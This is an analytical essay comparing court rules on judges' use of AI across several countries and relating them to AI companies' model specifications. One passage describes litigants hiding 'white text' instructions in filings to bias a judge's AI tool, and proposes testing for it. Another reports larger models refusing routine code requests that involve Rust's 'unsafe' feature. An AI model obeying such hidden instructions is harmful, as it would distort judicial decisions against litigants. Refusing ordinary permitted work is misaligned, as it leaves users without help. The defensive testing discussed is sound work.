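| Audit | Regular for high-risk tools | At least yearly, in-house | Not in the guidance |
| Incident report | To the national committee within 72 hours | To the AI secretariat immediately | Data incidents, to the Judicial Office |
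| Suspension | Suspension or withdrawal | By the AI committee | Not in the guidance |

In Brazil, the court that buys or builds an AI tool decides its risk class, and the annex to the National Council of Justice (CNJ) resolution treats a task that only prepares for a high-risk one as low-risk. A tool that picks out the evidence a judge should weigh could therefore be classed as low-risk, although it largely determines what the judge sees. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), also argue that decisive stages of judging fall outside the resolution's controls. The national AI committee can reclassify such a tool, but only if it notices it.

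If the court classes the tool as high-risk, representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders can follow the impact assessment and read the reports. When there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar and the prosecutors can also ask the national committee to consider an audit. But these groups and the civil-society members can only speak on the committee, not vote. Judges, the judicial schools and CNJ's own members and staff hold all the votes.

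Under the Supreme Court of India's draft, a High Court's AI committee would approve a tool, receive its audit reports and decide whether to suspend it. A committee that approved a bad tool would therefore have to find and admit its own mistake.

Under the Indian draft, the authorities may order a closed trial of an AI tool before it is approved, with a time limit and written criteria. For example, a court could run a summarising tool on 200 old eviction files and count how often it left out a payment. This would measure the tool's mistakes, but not how many a busy judge would catch. The draft doesn't require a trial, and it lets the authorities decide which cases are "suitable" for one.

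Brazilian courts must register high-risk tools in Sinapses before starting development, and low-risk tools before putting them into use. Any electronic case system that uses AI must also list the models, their versions and their Sinapses codes on its main screen. If the list is up to date, a judge could see from it that the supplier had changed the model.

An Indian register would list each tool along with its impact assessments, audit results and incidents. But publication is "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security", so a cautious court could put very little of it online. Each High Court would also have to publish a yearly report summarising its tools, audits and incidents. That requirement has no such qualification, and the report may be more useful to outsiders than the register.

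The biggest gap in India's compliance checks is the lack of a usage log. Courts must declare their AI use on a form, but the draft contains no general duty to log each use automatically. An auditor could therefore show that a summarising tool omits bank statements from long files, but be unable to list the cases affected.

Under the draft, audits would be in-house. A court may "under no circumstances" share source code, algorithms or datasets with a third party for an audit outside its premises. This protects confidential material, but few courts employ people who can audit a large language model. The draft might allow an outside specialist to do the work inside the courthouse, although "in-house" suggests that the drafters wanted the court's own staff. Brazil's approach is more practical. Auditors do not need unrestricted access to source code, and a court or the national committee can order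 an external audit of the published account of a tool's costs, results and risks. An auditor would probably learn more about a summarising tool by running files with known contents through it than by reading its code.

Brazil and India both define incidents broadly. In Brazil they include anything that harms the system's operation, data security or the service, and the court's report must give the cause and the correction. In India an erroneous output counts if it creates a substantial risk of harm, and the secretariat must pass what it learns to other High Courts. This could keep a court in Chennai from repeating a mistake made in Mumbai. However, someone has to notice the error first, and in India the officer who must report it is also responsible for supervising the tool and may worry that the report will reflect badly on them.

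A court can suspend an AI tool only if it can manage without the tool. If a court has stopped employing stenographers because software transcribes all testimony, its committee will hesitate to suspend the software, even when it has good reason to. To address this, India's draft would require each High Court to keep a fallback procedure and test it periodically.

The English system is cheaper and probably faster. It may work well, but litigants have no public register or audit report they can use to check whether it does.

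### What the checks have produced so far

Brazil has published the most on compliance checks. On 5 November 2025 the national committee sent a circular to the state, regional federal and regional labour courts asking about their AI projects, according to CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting two days later. CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) covers the 51 courts that answered. Of these, 33 (64.7%) had AI in operation and another eight were developing or piloting it.

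The project counts by starting year in CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) add up to 157, of which 128 are for 2024 or 2025. Generative AI was the most common type.

Courts reported these 157 projects on a survey form, so the figure does not show how many systems they have registered on Sinapses. The survey suggests that the register was incomplete, because a committee with a full register would have had less need to send out forms, though courts had until March 2026 to bring existing projects into line with the resolution. The survey may also have missed some use, since IT staff filled in 78% of the institutional forms and would not necessarily know which chatbots judges pay for with their own money.

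The survey also found that courts were not sharing their work well, although the resolution tells them to and discourages them from building a tool that another court already has. CNJ (2025) recorded in the minutes of its December meeting that most tools were still used only by the court that made them and were not widely shared through Sinapses. If twenty courts each build a summarising tool, each tool needs its own assessment and audits.

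California's rule produces even less data on compliance. Under *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies*, any court that did not prohibit generative AI had to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The rule covers 65 courts: 58 superior courts, six courts of appeal and the state supreme court. It does not require them to publish their policies or send them to the Judicial Council, so it produces no count of how many met the deadline, though the council could get one by emailing the courts' administrators.

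India's system for checking compliance has produced nothing yet because the regulations are still a draft. If they take effect, the secretariats will have a year to review the tools courts already use, such as Kerala's compulsory transcription software.

### What legal force the texts have

Guidance such as the English judiciary's or CEPEJ's has no legal force of its own, but a disciplinary body may consider it when deciding what a careful judge would have done.

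An administrative policy such as New York's works like an employer's instructions. A clerk who ignores it can lose access to AI tools or face workplace discipline. The policy is harder to enforce against judges, because a separate state commission disciplines them, not the administrators who wrote the policy.

California's rule of court has the force of law, but a clerk's duties come from the policy that each court writes. The rule sets no penalty for a court that never writes a policy.

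A resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice binds the courts the council oversees, because the constitution gives it control over their administration and over judges' compliance with their duties. The Supreme Court, which runs VICTOR, one of the country's best-known judicial AI systems, ruled in 2005 that the council has no authority over it, so the court can choose whether to follow the resolution. The council has also limited the powers of the AI committee, which monitors compliance "without disciplinary character" but can set deadlines for corrections and refer irregularities to a body with disciplinary power.

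The CNJ amended the resolution in 2026 but kept its rules on mentioning and recording AI-assisted drafting, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026).

India's draft would bind a court only once its chief justice brings it into force by notification, which could be done one provision at a time. This weakens even the nine prohibitions that no authority may relax, because a chief justice could decline to bring any of them into force.

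The European Union's AI Act is legislation that applies directly in every member state. Its duties for high-risk systems, including those that assist judges, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then must generally comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document their systems and build in logging. Courts will have to assign competent people to oversee each system, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effect on fundamental rights.

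The EU AI Act has a gap similar to Brazil's. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may fall outside the high-risk class, and a supplier could argue that summarising a case file is preparatory. Suppliers that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies, including courts, can be fined.

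### Four questions to ask of a provision

Legal force alone does not make a provision enforceable. A provision has to pass four tests in practice:

1. Can someone other than the judge see a breach?
2. Is the duty definite enough for two inspectors to agree on whether somebody broke it?
3. Does some body have the power to act?
4. Does a consequence follow that the person or court would want to avoid?

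The table applies these tests to eleven provisions, ordered roughly from most to least enforceable. It treats India's draft as if it were in force.

| Provision | Others can see a breach | Definite | Body with power | Consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk scoring (India) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enforceable: the score appears in the output, and the committee can suspend the tool |
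| Approved products only (New York) | On court devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enforceable on court devices, where the court can block a product, but not on private phones |
| Automatic record of AI-assisted drafting (Brazil) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correction deadline | Enforceable for the courts' own tools, because software makes the record |
| Certificate for each transcript (India) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Mostly enforceable: anyone can see that a certificate is missing, but not that the officer signed it unread |
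| Judge accountable for the decision (India) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversal; discipline is rare | Partly enforceable: the judge cannot blame the tool, but seldom suffers personally |
| No nonpublic information in public AI systems (California) | Rarely | Yes | Each court | For staff | Partly enforceable: breaches leave few traces, and the policy need not cover judges deciding cases |
| Reasonable care to verify output (India) | After a visible error | No | Appeal court | Reversal | Partly enforceable: it catches invented cases but few omissions |
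| Label on work that is entirely AI output (California) | Rarely | Yes | Each court | Not stated | Weak: one human edit can remove the duty |
| Report on private AI subscriptions (Brazil) | No | Not until courts settle the form | Yes | Unclear | Weak: the judge is usually the only source |
| No judicial outcome by AI "alone" (India) | No | No | Yes | Suspension of the tool | Unenforceable against a judge who signs a draft unread |
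| Read the underlying documents (England) | No | Yes | No | None | Unenforceable: nobody else knows what the judge read |

The provisions near the top mostly concern something a technician or clerk can inspect, such as a product, an output or a missing signature, while those near the bottom depend on what a judge did alone. New York's decision to block ChatGPT on court devices shows the advantage of the first kind, because the product stopped working there and the court system did not have to catch or punish anyone.

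Small amendments would make some provisions checkable. California could require a label whenever AI produced the first draft of a public document, and require that draft to be kept on file. Two inspectors with access to the draft could then compare it with the finished leaflet. No similar amendment would make compliance checkable where a provision depends on the word "alone".

It would also be a mistake for a court to write only enforceable rules. The duty to read the file fails the test badly, but it would have helped the tenant more than any other provision in the table. A transcript certificate passes most of the test even if the officer signs forty of them in ten minutes. The test shows where a court can rely on inspection and where it needs another way to influence judges.

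### How far a court can watch its judges

A court's system could easily record when a judge opened an AI draft, how long it stayed on screen and when he signed it. If he signed 300 drafts a month, each after forty seconds, the log would be fairly strong evidence that he was not reading them.

A log of how long a judge keeps each draft open would be weak evidence about any single case. The judge might have read the paper file the night before, or left another draft open during lunch. More seriously, whoever holds the log could use it to pressure judges. A court president with influence over promotions might ask why one judge takes twice as long as her colleagues.

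Judges have resisted this kind of monitoring before. In 2001, federal judges in the US Ninth Circuit ordered staff to disconnect software that monitored internet use on court computers. The software was meant mainly to detect music and pornography, which are much less sensitive than a record of a judge's legal questions.

Some rules limit the oversight of judges. India's draft forbids using AI for the surveillance or continuous monitoring of judicial officers, unless a law specifically authorises it. An ordinary usage log would probably be lawful, since it does not need AI, but using a model to search the logs for hasty judges would not be. The EU's AI Act allows national authorities to supervise high-risk systems in courts, but they may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. An inspector could therefore examine a summarising tool but could not ask a judge why she trusted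 its summary.

These limits are reasonable, but they do not justify keeping no log. A court could record the tool, its version, the case number and the time, leave out the judge's prompts, and store the output under seal. A small committee of judges from another court could open the record when an appeal or a disciplinary complaint gave a specific reason to do so. The court could publish totals without naming anyone.

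### Why binding text is hard to agree

The American federal judiciary has spent three years studying whether AI requires new rules of evidence. The project has stalled, for reasons that help explain why so many courts settle for guidance. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules, sets out two draft rules in his May 2026 report (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Both cover evidence that parties put before a court, not judges' own use of AI.

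Draft Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony. One example is a facial-recognition match presented by an employee who ran the system but does not know how it works. The party would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. It would usually need an expert to show this, and would have to give the other side notice.

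The second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or other items made with generative AI. A party who challenges a video would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The side relying on the video would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The first requirement would stop a defendant from forcing a costly inquiry just by calling every recording a fake.

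The committee released an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought a rule was premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already affecting criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or whether good validation tests could be enough.

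In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which might still cover a breathalyzer. The committee decided to have technical experts review the text in the autumn before republishing it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The article mentions the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

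The committee plans to keep a finished rule on deepfakes in reserve until courts need it. It is cautious partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That figure leaves out deepfakes convincing enough to go unchallenged. Having a rule ready seems sensible because an ordinary amendment takes years.

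Waiting on Rule 707 is harder to defend. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He adds in his abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that the states have not agreed on a solution either. Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements. Furman's committee thought that rule probably did not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. In Ontario, by contrast, a rules committee has drafted civil rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

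An evidence rule would do well on the four-part test. The opposing lawyer sees the evidence and can object, the judge can exclude it, and an appeal court can review the ruling. The people such a rule would burden therefore have good reason to fight over its wording. Guidance for judges meets less resistance. The federal judiciary set up an AI task force in 2025, and its judges had interim guidance by that July.

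### What guidance can do without enforcement

That federal guidance tells judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check everything it produces. The judiciary did not publish it, and its contents came out in a letter to Senator Grassley, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Keeping guidance secret removes much of its value, because a lawyer cannot quote it in an appeal and a law clerk looking for a job cannot ask whether a judge follows it.

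Published guidance has a better chance of working because judges care about their reputation among other judges, and most want to do the job properly. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo, describes how he built AI into his office's routine. He says he talked with colleagues, read about the subject and discussed it openly with his staff, whom he constantly reminds to check everything. This is his own account, but none of these steps depended on outside inspection.

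The randomised trial in Pakistan is stronger evidence, because the targeted course changed how judges used AI without any threat of a penalty. However, the course taught a specific skill with a specific tool, and a judge who receives a PDF of general principles may not change how they use AI.

Outside pressure, such as Grassley's letters to the two federal judges, can also substitute for enforcement, but a judge who expects public criticism may find a ban on AI safer than learning to use it well. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from embracing the technology than from a ban like Judge Neals's.

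The most discouraging figure comes from Brazil, where only 5.5% of judges systematically say when they use AI, according to CNJ data reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Judges who don't disclose their use are not breaking a rule, because the resolution leaves the choice to them. The figure therefore reflects a text that merely permits disclosure, and guidance that urged judges to disclose might lead more of them to do so. Training can also spread a weak rule. According to the manual for judges that Queiroz describes, from the judicial school in Rio de Janeiro, AI can help at nearly every stage of a decision without the judge telling the parties.

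Many judges in the United States have had no training in AI. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reports that judges are trying AI tools despite the lack of mandatory training. The National Center for State Courts offers a free course to state and federal judges, but those who volunteer for it are probably the more careful ones.

Courts could fix this by requiring judges to take a course before they get access, as New York does for its approved products. Attendance is easy to define and observe, and a judge who skips the course does not get a login. The course would not ensure that she reads page 94, but it would at least teach her why she should.

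## What the rules teach about specifying AI behaviour

Most of what court rules require, such as training for judges, changes how people work, not the AI model. AI companies write rules for the model itself. OpenAI has a Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in 2026. These texts and the court rules are all behavioural specifications, which are written statements of what an AI system, or the people using it, must, may and must not do.

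A company can train a model to follow such a text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, called Constitutional AI. A copy of the model criticises an answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. Later, a model decides which of two answers fits a principle better, and those decisions are used to train the final model. Courts have no comparable way to make judges absorb new guidance, which they may read once and forget.

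Court rules and specifications of AI behaviour can both guide people as well as models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec mainly for people, such as its staff, users and policymakers, so that they can see what it intends and argue about it. Court rules can also affect how a model behaves, through a contract or a software setting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. Judges' behaviour can't either, so a court has to decide which rules to apply to the software and which to the judge.

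### Settings, tests and duties

| Provision | As a setting | As a test of the model | What stays with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web access (England) | Switch it off for every account | Not needed | Checking the law elsewhere |
| Record of AI-assisted drafting (Brazil) | Log each use automatically | Not needed | Reporting use of outside tools |
| No risk scoring (India) | Remove score fields from the tool | Ask for a flight-risk rating in many wordings | Not seeking a score elsewhere |
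| No proposed sentence (a stricter court) | Hard to block by setting | Ask for a sentence, openly and indirectly | Deciding the sentence |
| No obeying instructions hidden in filings | Reveal or strip invisible text | Plant instructions in test filings | Noticing odd output |
| Independent judgment | None | None | All of it |

The provisions on switching off web access and on automatic logging are simple because they concern what the software can do, whatever anyone types into it. A technician can set up each one once, and no judge has to remember the rule afterwards.

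A court usually has to test whether a model follows a rule about what its answers may contain. India's draft would let a model propose a sentence as advice, but a stricter court might want the model to decline. The court could take 100 old files and write three requests for each: one that asks for a sentence, one that asks what a typical judge would impose, and one that asks the model to finish half-written sentencing remarks. If the model declined all 300, the court could be about 95% confident that it would propose a sentence less than 1% of the time, provided that judges' real requests resemble the test. If judges made 5,000 such requests a year, the model could still propose up to 50 sentences.

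The test should also include requests the model should accept. A summary of the prosecutor's arguments has to mention the sentence the prosecutor wants, and a model that has learned to avoid sentencing might leave it out. Models do overreact in this way. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, describe larger models that refused a routine request for code because it involved a Rust programming language feature called "unsafe", while smaller models answered it.

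OpenAI uses a set of scenarios, presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. But a published specification does not always have a matching test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, whose safety documentation discusses avoiding actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. A court would care a great deal about that behaviour, so it should ask suppliers which of the court's provisions they have tested, and how.

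At least one English provision puts the burden of catching hidden instructions on the wrong party, the judge. A litigant can use white letters on a white page to hide an instruction to the judge's AI tool to present that side's case favourably. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges about this "white text" and says it underscores their personal responsibility. Judges cannot see the text, but software could reveal it before the model reads the document. The court could also plant hidden instructions in 50 test filings to see whether the model follows them. OpenAI lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the risks that the model itself should guard against.

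A software setting cannot ensure that a judge exercises independent judgment. The software could block access to a summary until she had typed a list of the disputed issues, which might help, but it would only detect that she had typed something.

### Faults in India's draft

The draft by the Supreme Court of India's committee has 57 regulations. Most of its drafting faults are simple to fix, and other institutions could easily repeat them.

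Regulation 20 calls all nine of its prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable", but two of them, on training with personal data and on monitoring judges, contain exceptions. Three more apply only under a condition. For example, one forbids sentencing by AI only when there is no human in the loop. The exceptions are mostly sensible, but the label does harm because a committee that has seen exceptions to two "absolute" bans may expect the ban on risk scoring, which has none, to allow them too. The drafters could move the conditional rules to another regulation and keep regulation 20 for bans without exceptions.

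Clause (e) of regulation 20 in the Supreme Court of India draft may forbid far more than intended. It bars any "opaque, or unexplainable" AI system from a court process that may materially affect someone's rights. The draft defines an explainable system as one that can give a lay reader a comprehensible account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind its output. A language model can write such an account, but nobody can be sure that it describes how the model reached its answer. If the account has to be true, clause (e) could ban language models from the research and summarising that regulation 19 permits, whereas almost any chatbot would satisfy the clause if the account only has to be comprehensible.

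Two other regulations add to the confusion. Regulation 7 imposes "heightened scrutiny" and restrictions on opaque systems in high-risk uses, which would be pointless if clause (e) had already banned those systems. Regulation 8 stops officers from blaming a "Black Box" system for a bad decision, which implies that courts will use such systems.

A supplier must document the workings of "High-Risk AI Tools", but the term is undefined. Regulation 7 mentions "high-risk applications affecting personal liberty or any lawful right", which may indicate what the term means. If that is the definition, nearly every tool used in a case qualifies, because litigation is about rights. A supplier would argue that the term covers only tools used for bail and sentencing. A list of purposes, like the annex to Brazil's resolution, would settle most of these arguments.

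Regulations 16 and 17 also conflict with regulations 7 and 12. Regulation 16 sets a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption "unless proved otherwise" and requires any restriction to go no further than the concern behind it. Regulation 17 is headed "Innovation over Restraint". Regulation 12 calls for stronger safeguards, including "independent oversight", where a tool poses a higher risk to liberty or rights. But regulation 38 requires courts to audit their tools in-house.

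A supplier might offer a tool that summarises bail files but have no figures on how often it omits evidence. Regulation 16 favours approval because nobody has proved the tool harmful. Regulation 12 favours caution, and regulation 35 requires an assessment of the tool's errors before approval. The draft does not say which regulation takes priority. One added sentence could settle this by limiting regulation 16's presumption to tools that have passed their assessment.

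OpenAI handles conflicts of this kind by ranking its rules, whereas India's general principles are unranked. Each part of the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. The model will mock a user who asks it to, because the rule against abuse is a low-ranking default, but no user can override the rule against helping with a bomb.

The disclosure duty is misplaced in the definition of generative AI, regulation 3(1)(y), and, more seriously, it conflicts with regulation 43. The duty requires filers to verify AI-generated content through "a designated centralised mechanism", which the authorities have yet to choose, while regulation 43 requires only a signed declaration. A lawyer who attached only the declaration would comply with regulation 43 but breach regulation 3(1)(y). Until the mechanism exists, nobody could lawfully file AI-generated text. Regulation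 43 also refers to forms in two annexures, which are missing from the published draft.

Regulation 52 provides a remedy only for harm from the uses that regulation 20 prohibits, so it may not cover outcome prediction, which regulation 16 forbids. Regulation 53 preserves remedies under other laws. Under regulation 23, a new national body hears grievances about any use of AI, but it can only recommend action. The drafters could fix this by extending regulation 52 to every breach of the regulations.

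### Rewriting a review clause

Many court rules contain some version of the clause "A human must review AI output." It does not specify which human, what they should compare the output with, or what happens if they find a mistake. For AI summaries of case files, a testable version could read:

1. Before opening the summary, the judge, or a clerk whom the judge has named for that case, lists the disputed issues from the pleadings.
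2. The same person opens the page cited for each statement of fact in the summary. They then go through every exhibit in the file for material on a listed issue that the summary leaves out.
3. The case system stores the summary, the tool's version, the reviewer's name, the list of issues and every correction.
4. If the reviewer finds a false statement, or an omission that bears on a listed issue, the judge sets the summary aside and works from the file. The reviewer reports the error within two working days. After three reports in a month about one version of the tool, the court stops using that version for summaries until it has tested it again.

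In the eviction case, the list would include how much rent the tenant owed when the landlord sued. A reviewer looking for evidence on that question would reach the bank statement on page 94. Two inspectors with access to the record could agree on whether the reviewer had made a list and could check it against the pleadings, but they could not tell whether the reviewer had looked at page 94 or just clicked past it.

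The rewritten clause is less simple than the old one. It covers only summaries, so translations, transcripts and draft reasons would each need their own version. It also requires an experienced judge who already knows the file to write a list she does not need. A court that depends on the tool would have a reason to treat omissions as minor, because it would lose the tool after three reports.

The biggest drawback is time, because the judge has to go back through the file to find what the summary left out. If the file is short, a judge who follows the clause properly might do better without the summary. That is useful for the court to know, and it would not have learned it under the old clause.

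Detailed rules can also be too long for people to follow. Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda of Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). They studied content moderation, which means deciding which conversations break a platform's rules. They wrote a detailed definition for each category of harm, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Three people and three language models then applied the same definitions to 392 conversations.

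For non-violent crime, the human reviewers failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. For harassment the rates were close, at 43 and 38. The human reviewers tended to flag whatever looked harmful without working through the definition. The models' agreement doesn't prove they were right, since all three could share a mistake, but the result suggests that long, exact instructions suit software better than people. A court that adopted the four steps above should build them into the screen where the judge opens the summary, since few judges would remember them after reading them in a PDF.

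### When careful readers disagree about a rule

Three recent studies have looked for ambiguity and conflict in the companies' specifications. Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired values at random and had models write requests in which the two conflicted. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

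Twelve models answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three models as judges. The judges found that all five had broken the spec in 1.1% of a random sample of the scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly with one another.

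Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of faults in the text. If five models give different answers and the judges fault all of them, perhaps no answer could have passed. That inference is reasonable but indirect. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that models may also differ because of their training or ability, and that outsiders do not know which version of the Spec a given model learned from. A test of behaviour will also miss a real contradiction if every model resolves it in the same way.

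The disagreements among the judges are more useful for courts. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, an OpenAI model wrote a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as a parent had asked. One judge found no false statement in it, while another thought that leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. Every sentence in the summary of the tenant's file was true, but two careful judges could disagree in the same way about whether it meets a rule that AI summaries must be "accurate".

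Xie and colleagues looked for contradictions in the Spec. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had Claude Opus 5 search each group. The model could report a contradiction only if it described a concrete situation in which both rules applied, explained why no response could satisfy both, and showed that nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13, and two human reviewers confirmed five, at a total cost of about $56. When the researchers instead gave a model the whole text and asked for contradictions, it reported 16, but checking confirmed none of them.

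One confirmed conflict between two rules could easily arise in court. A developer asks a model to translate the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and do nothing else. Under one rule the model should translate without comment, and under another it should point out the false premise. In court it should clearly translate without comment, because a translator who corrected a witness would be changing the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update had just clarified how models should handle false premises, but this evidently did not settle how the two rules fit together.

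Another of the five claimed contradictions is less convincing. One rule permits the model to reassure an anxious parent, and another forbids flattery. A model that offers no reassurance obeys both, so this is hardly a contradiction by the researchers' own definition.

He and colleagues measured how much readers disagree over a single rule. They adapted 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution and asked five openly available models whether real chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them. Telling all five models to read a rule in the same way, such as narrowly or by its purpose, usually reduced the disagreement. Lawyers use similar conventions to interpret statutes.

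The researchers also had a model reword five of the most disputed rules. They measured disagreement among twelve ways of reading each rule, on a scale from 0 (all twelve agree) to 1 (an even split). A single dissent gives about 0.41. The rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413 on average, and a reworded version about prioritising actions that reduce global risks scored 0.033.

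In at least one case, the revision that increased agreement also weakened the rule. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" them, and its score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a reply that never mentions torture complies with the new rule and arguably breaches the old one. Drafters of court rules face the same temptation to weaken a rule to get agreement. "The judge must not sign an unread draft" is easier to agree on than "the judge must evaluate the evidence independently", but it requires much less.

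The figures themselves do not apply to courts. The readers in the disagreement tests were models, the replies came mostly from ordinary chatbot use, and the rewording experiment used one model reading in twelve ways. Judges share legal training and can consult colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how often judges disagree about an AI rule, although a small study could give 30 of them India's draft and the same ten situations, then count how often their answers differ.

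Xie and colleagues' method carries over better. Requiring a concrete situation for every alleged conflict would help any drafting committee, because it removes purely theoretical objections. But the method only detects conflicts between rules, so it would miss other faults in India's draft, such as an undefined term or a missing annexure.

### Precise rules or broad standards

A precise rule, such as a ban on typing docket numbers into a public chatbot, tells readers exactly what to do, while a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves them to work it out but lasts longer. England and Wales revised its guidance twice in 2025, and parts of the latest version are already tied to particular products. It tells judges to switch off chat history where they can, names ChatGPT and Google Gemini as offering the option, and notes that the services should then delete conversations after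 30 days. Either company could make this advice wrong by changing its settings. The duty to check AI output before using it will last longer because it doesn't depend on how either product works.

Even a company that controls the model has trouble keeping precise rules current. OpenAI's Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learned to do this without the rule. The August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that predate the current reasoning systems. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead. India's regulations could not change that quickly, because the chief justices would have to bring changes into force court by court.

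Vague wording also helps a text get adopted, as He and colleagues note, because drafters who disagree can each expect their own reading to prevail. The people who apply the text then have to deal with the disagreement.

OpenAI makes a good argument for detailed rules. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide every hard question itself. More intelligent models would not solve this, because intelligence does not determine which values should give way when they conflict. A rule that judges should use AI responsibly has the same problem. Each judge must decide whether using a chatbot to draft an opinion is responsible, and critics have no specific text to cite.

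Courts could put the standard in the binding text and list products and settings in a dated annex that an administrator may change quickly. Worked examples would help clarify wording that falls between the two in specificity. The Model Spec pairs acceptable and unacceptable replies to the same request. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first requiring an ethical justification. India's drafters could add examples showing that the ban on decisions by AI "alone" covers a judge who signs an AI-written draft after forty seconds, but not one who asks a tool to check a decision she has already written.

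Examples also lead to disagreements about how far they extend. When a user asked for an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, all the OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues thought this contradicted the tobacco example, but others would say that a legal business is different from a false medical claim. Lawyers have long disagreed about precedents in the same way, but courts have a procedure for settling the dispute.

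### Institutions that lack a court's safeguards

He and colleagues argue that the right amount of vagueness depends on who corrects misreadings. Courts are unusually well placed to correct them. A judge normally publishes reasons, the losing party has a motive to find mistakes in them, and an appeal court can rule on what "independent judicial evaluation" means. Ten such rulings would make the phrase much clearer. Many judges also have secure tenure, so they can refuse to use a tool they think is unreliable without losing their jobs.

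A benefits office has weaker versions of these safeguards. Suppose a caseworker decides disability claims from AI summaries. The claimant may get a standard letter that explains little of the reasoning. Many countries allow an appeal, but a sick person with no lawyer may not bring one. A manager who wants sixty decisions a day can replace a caseworker who insists on reading the files. If the office copied a court's duty of independent judgment, probably nobody would define what it required, and a caseworker who took it seriously would risk being replaced.

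Hospitals also differ from courts in having no opposing party with a reason to check the file. If a doctor relies on an AI summary to send a patient home and the patient collapses, an appeal three months later would be too late.

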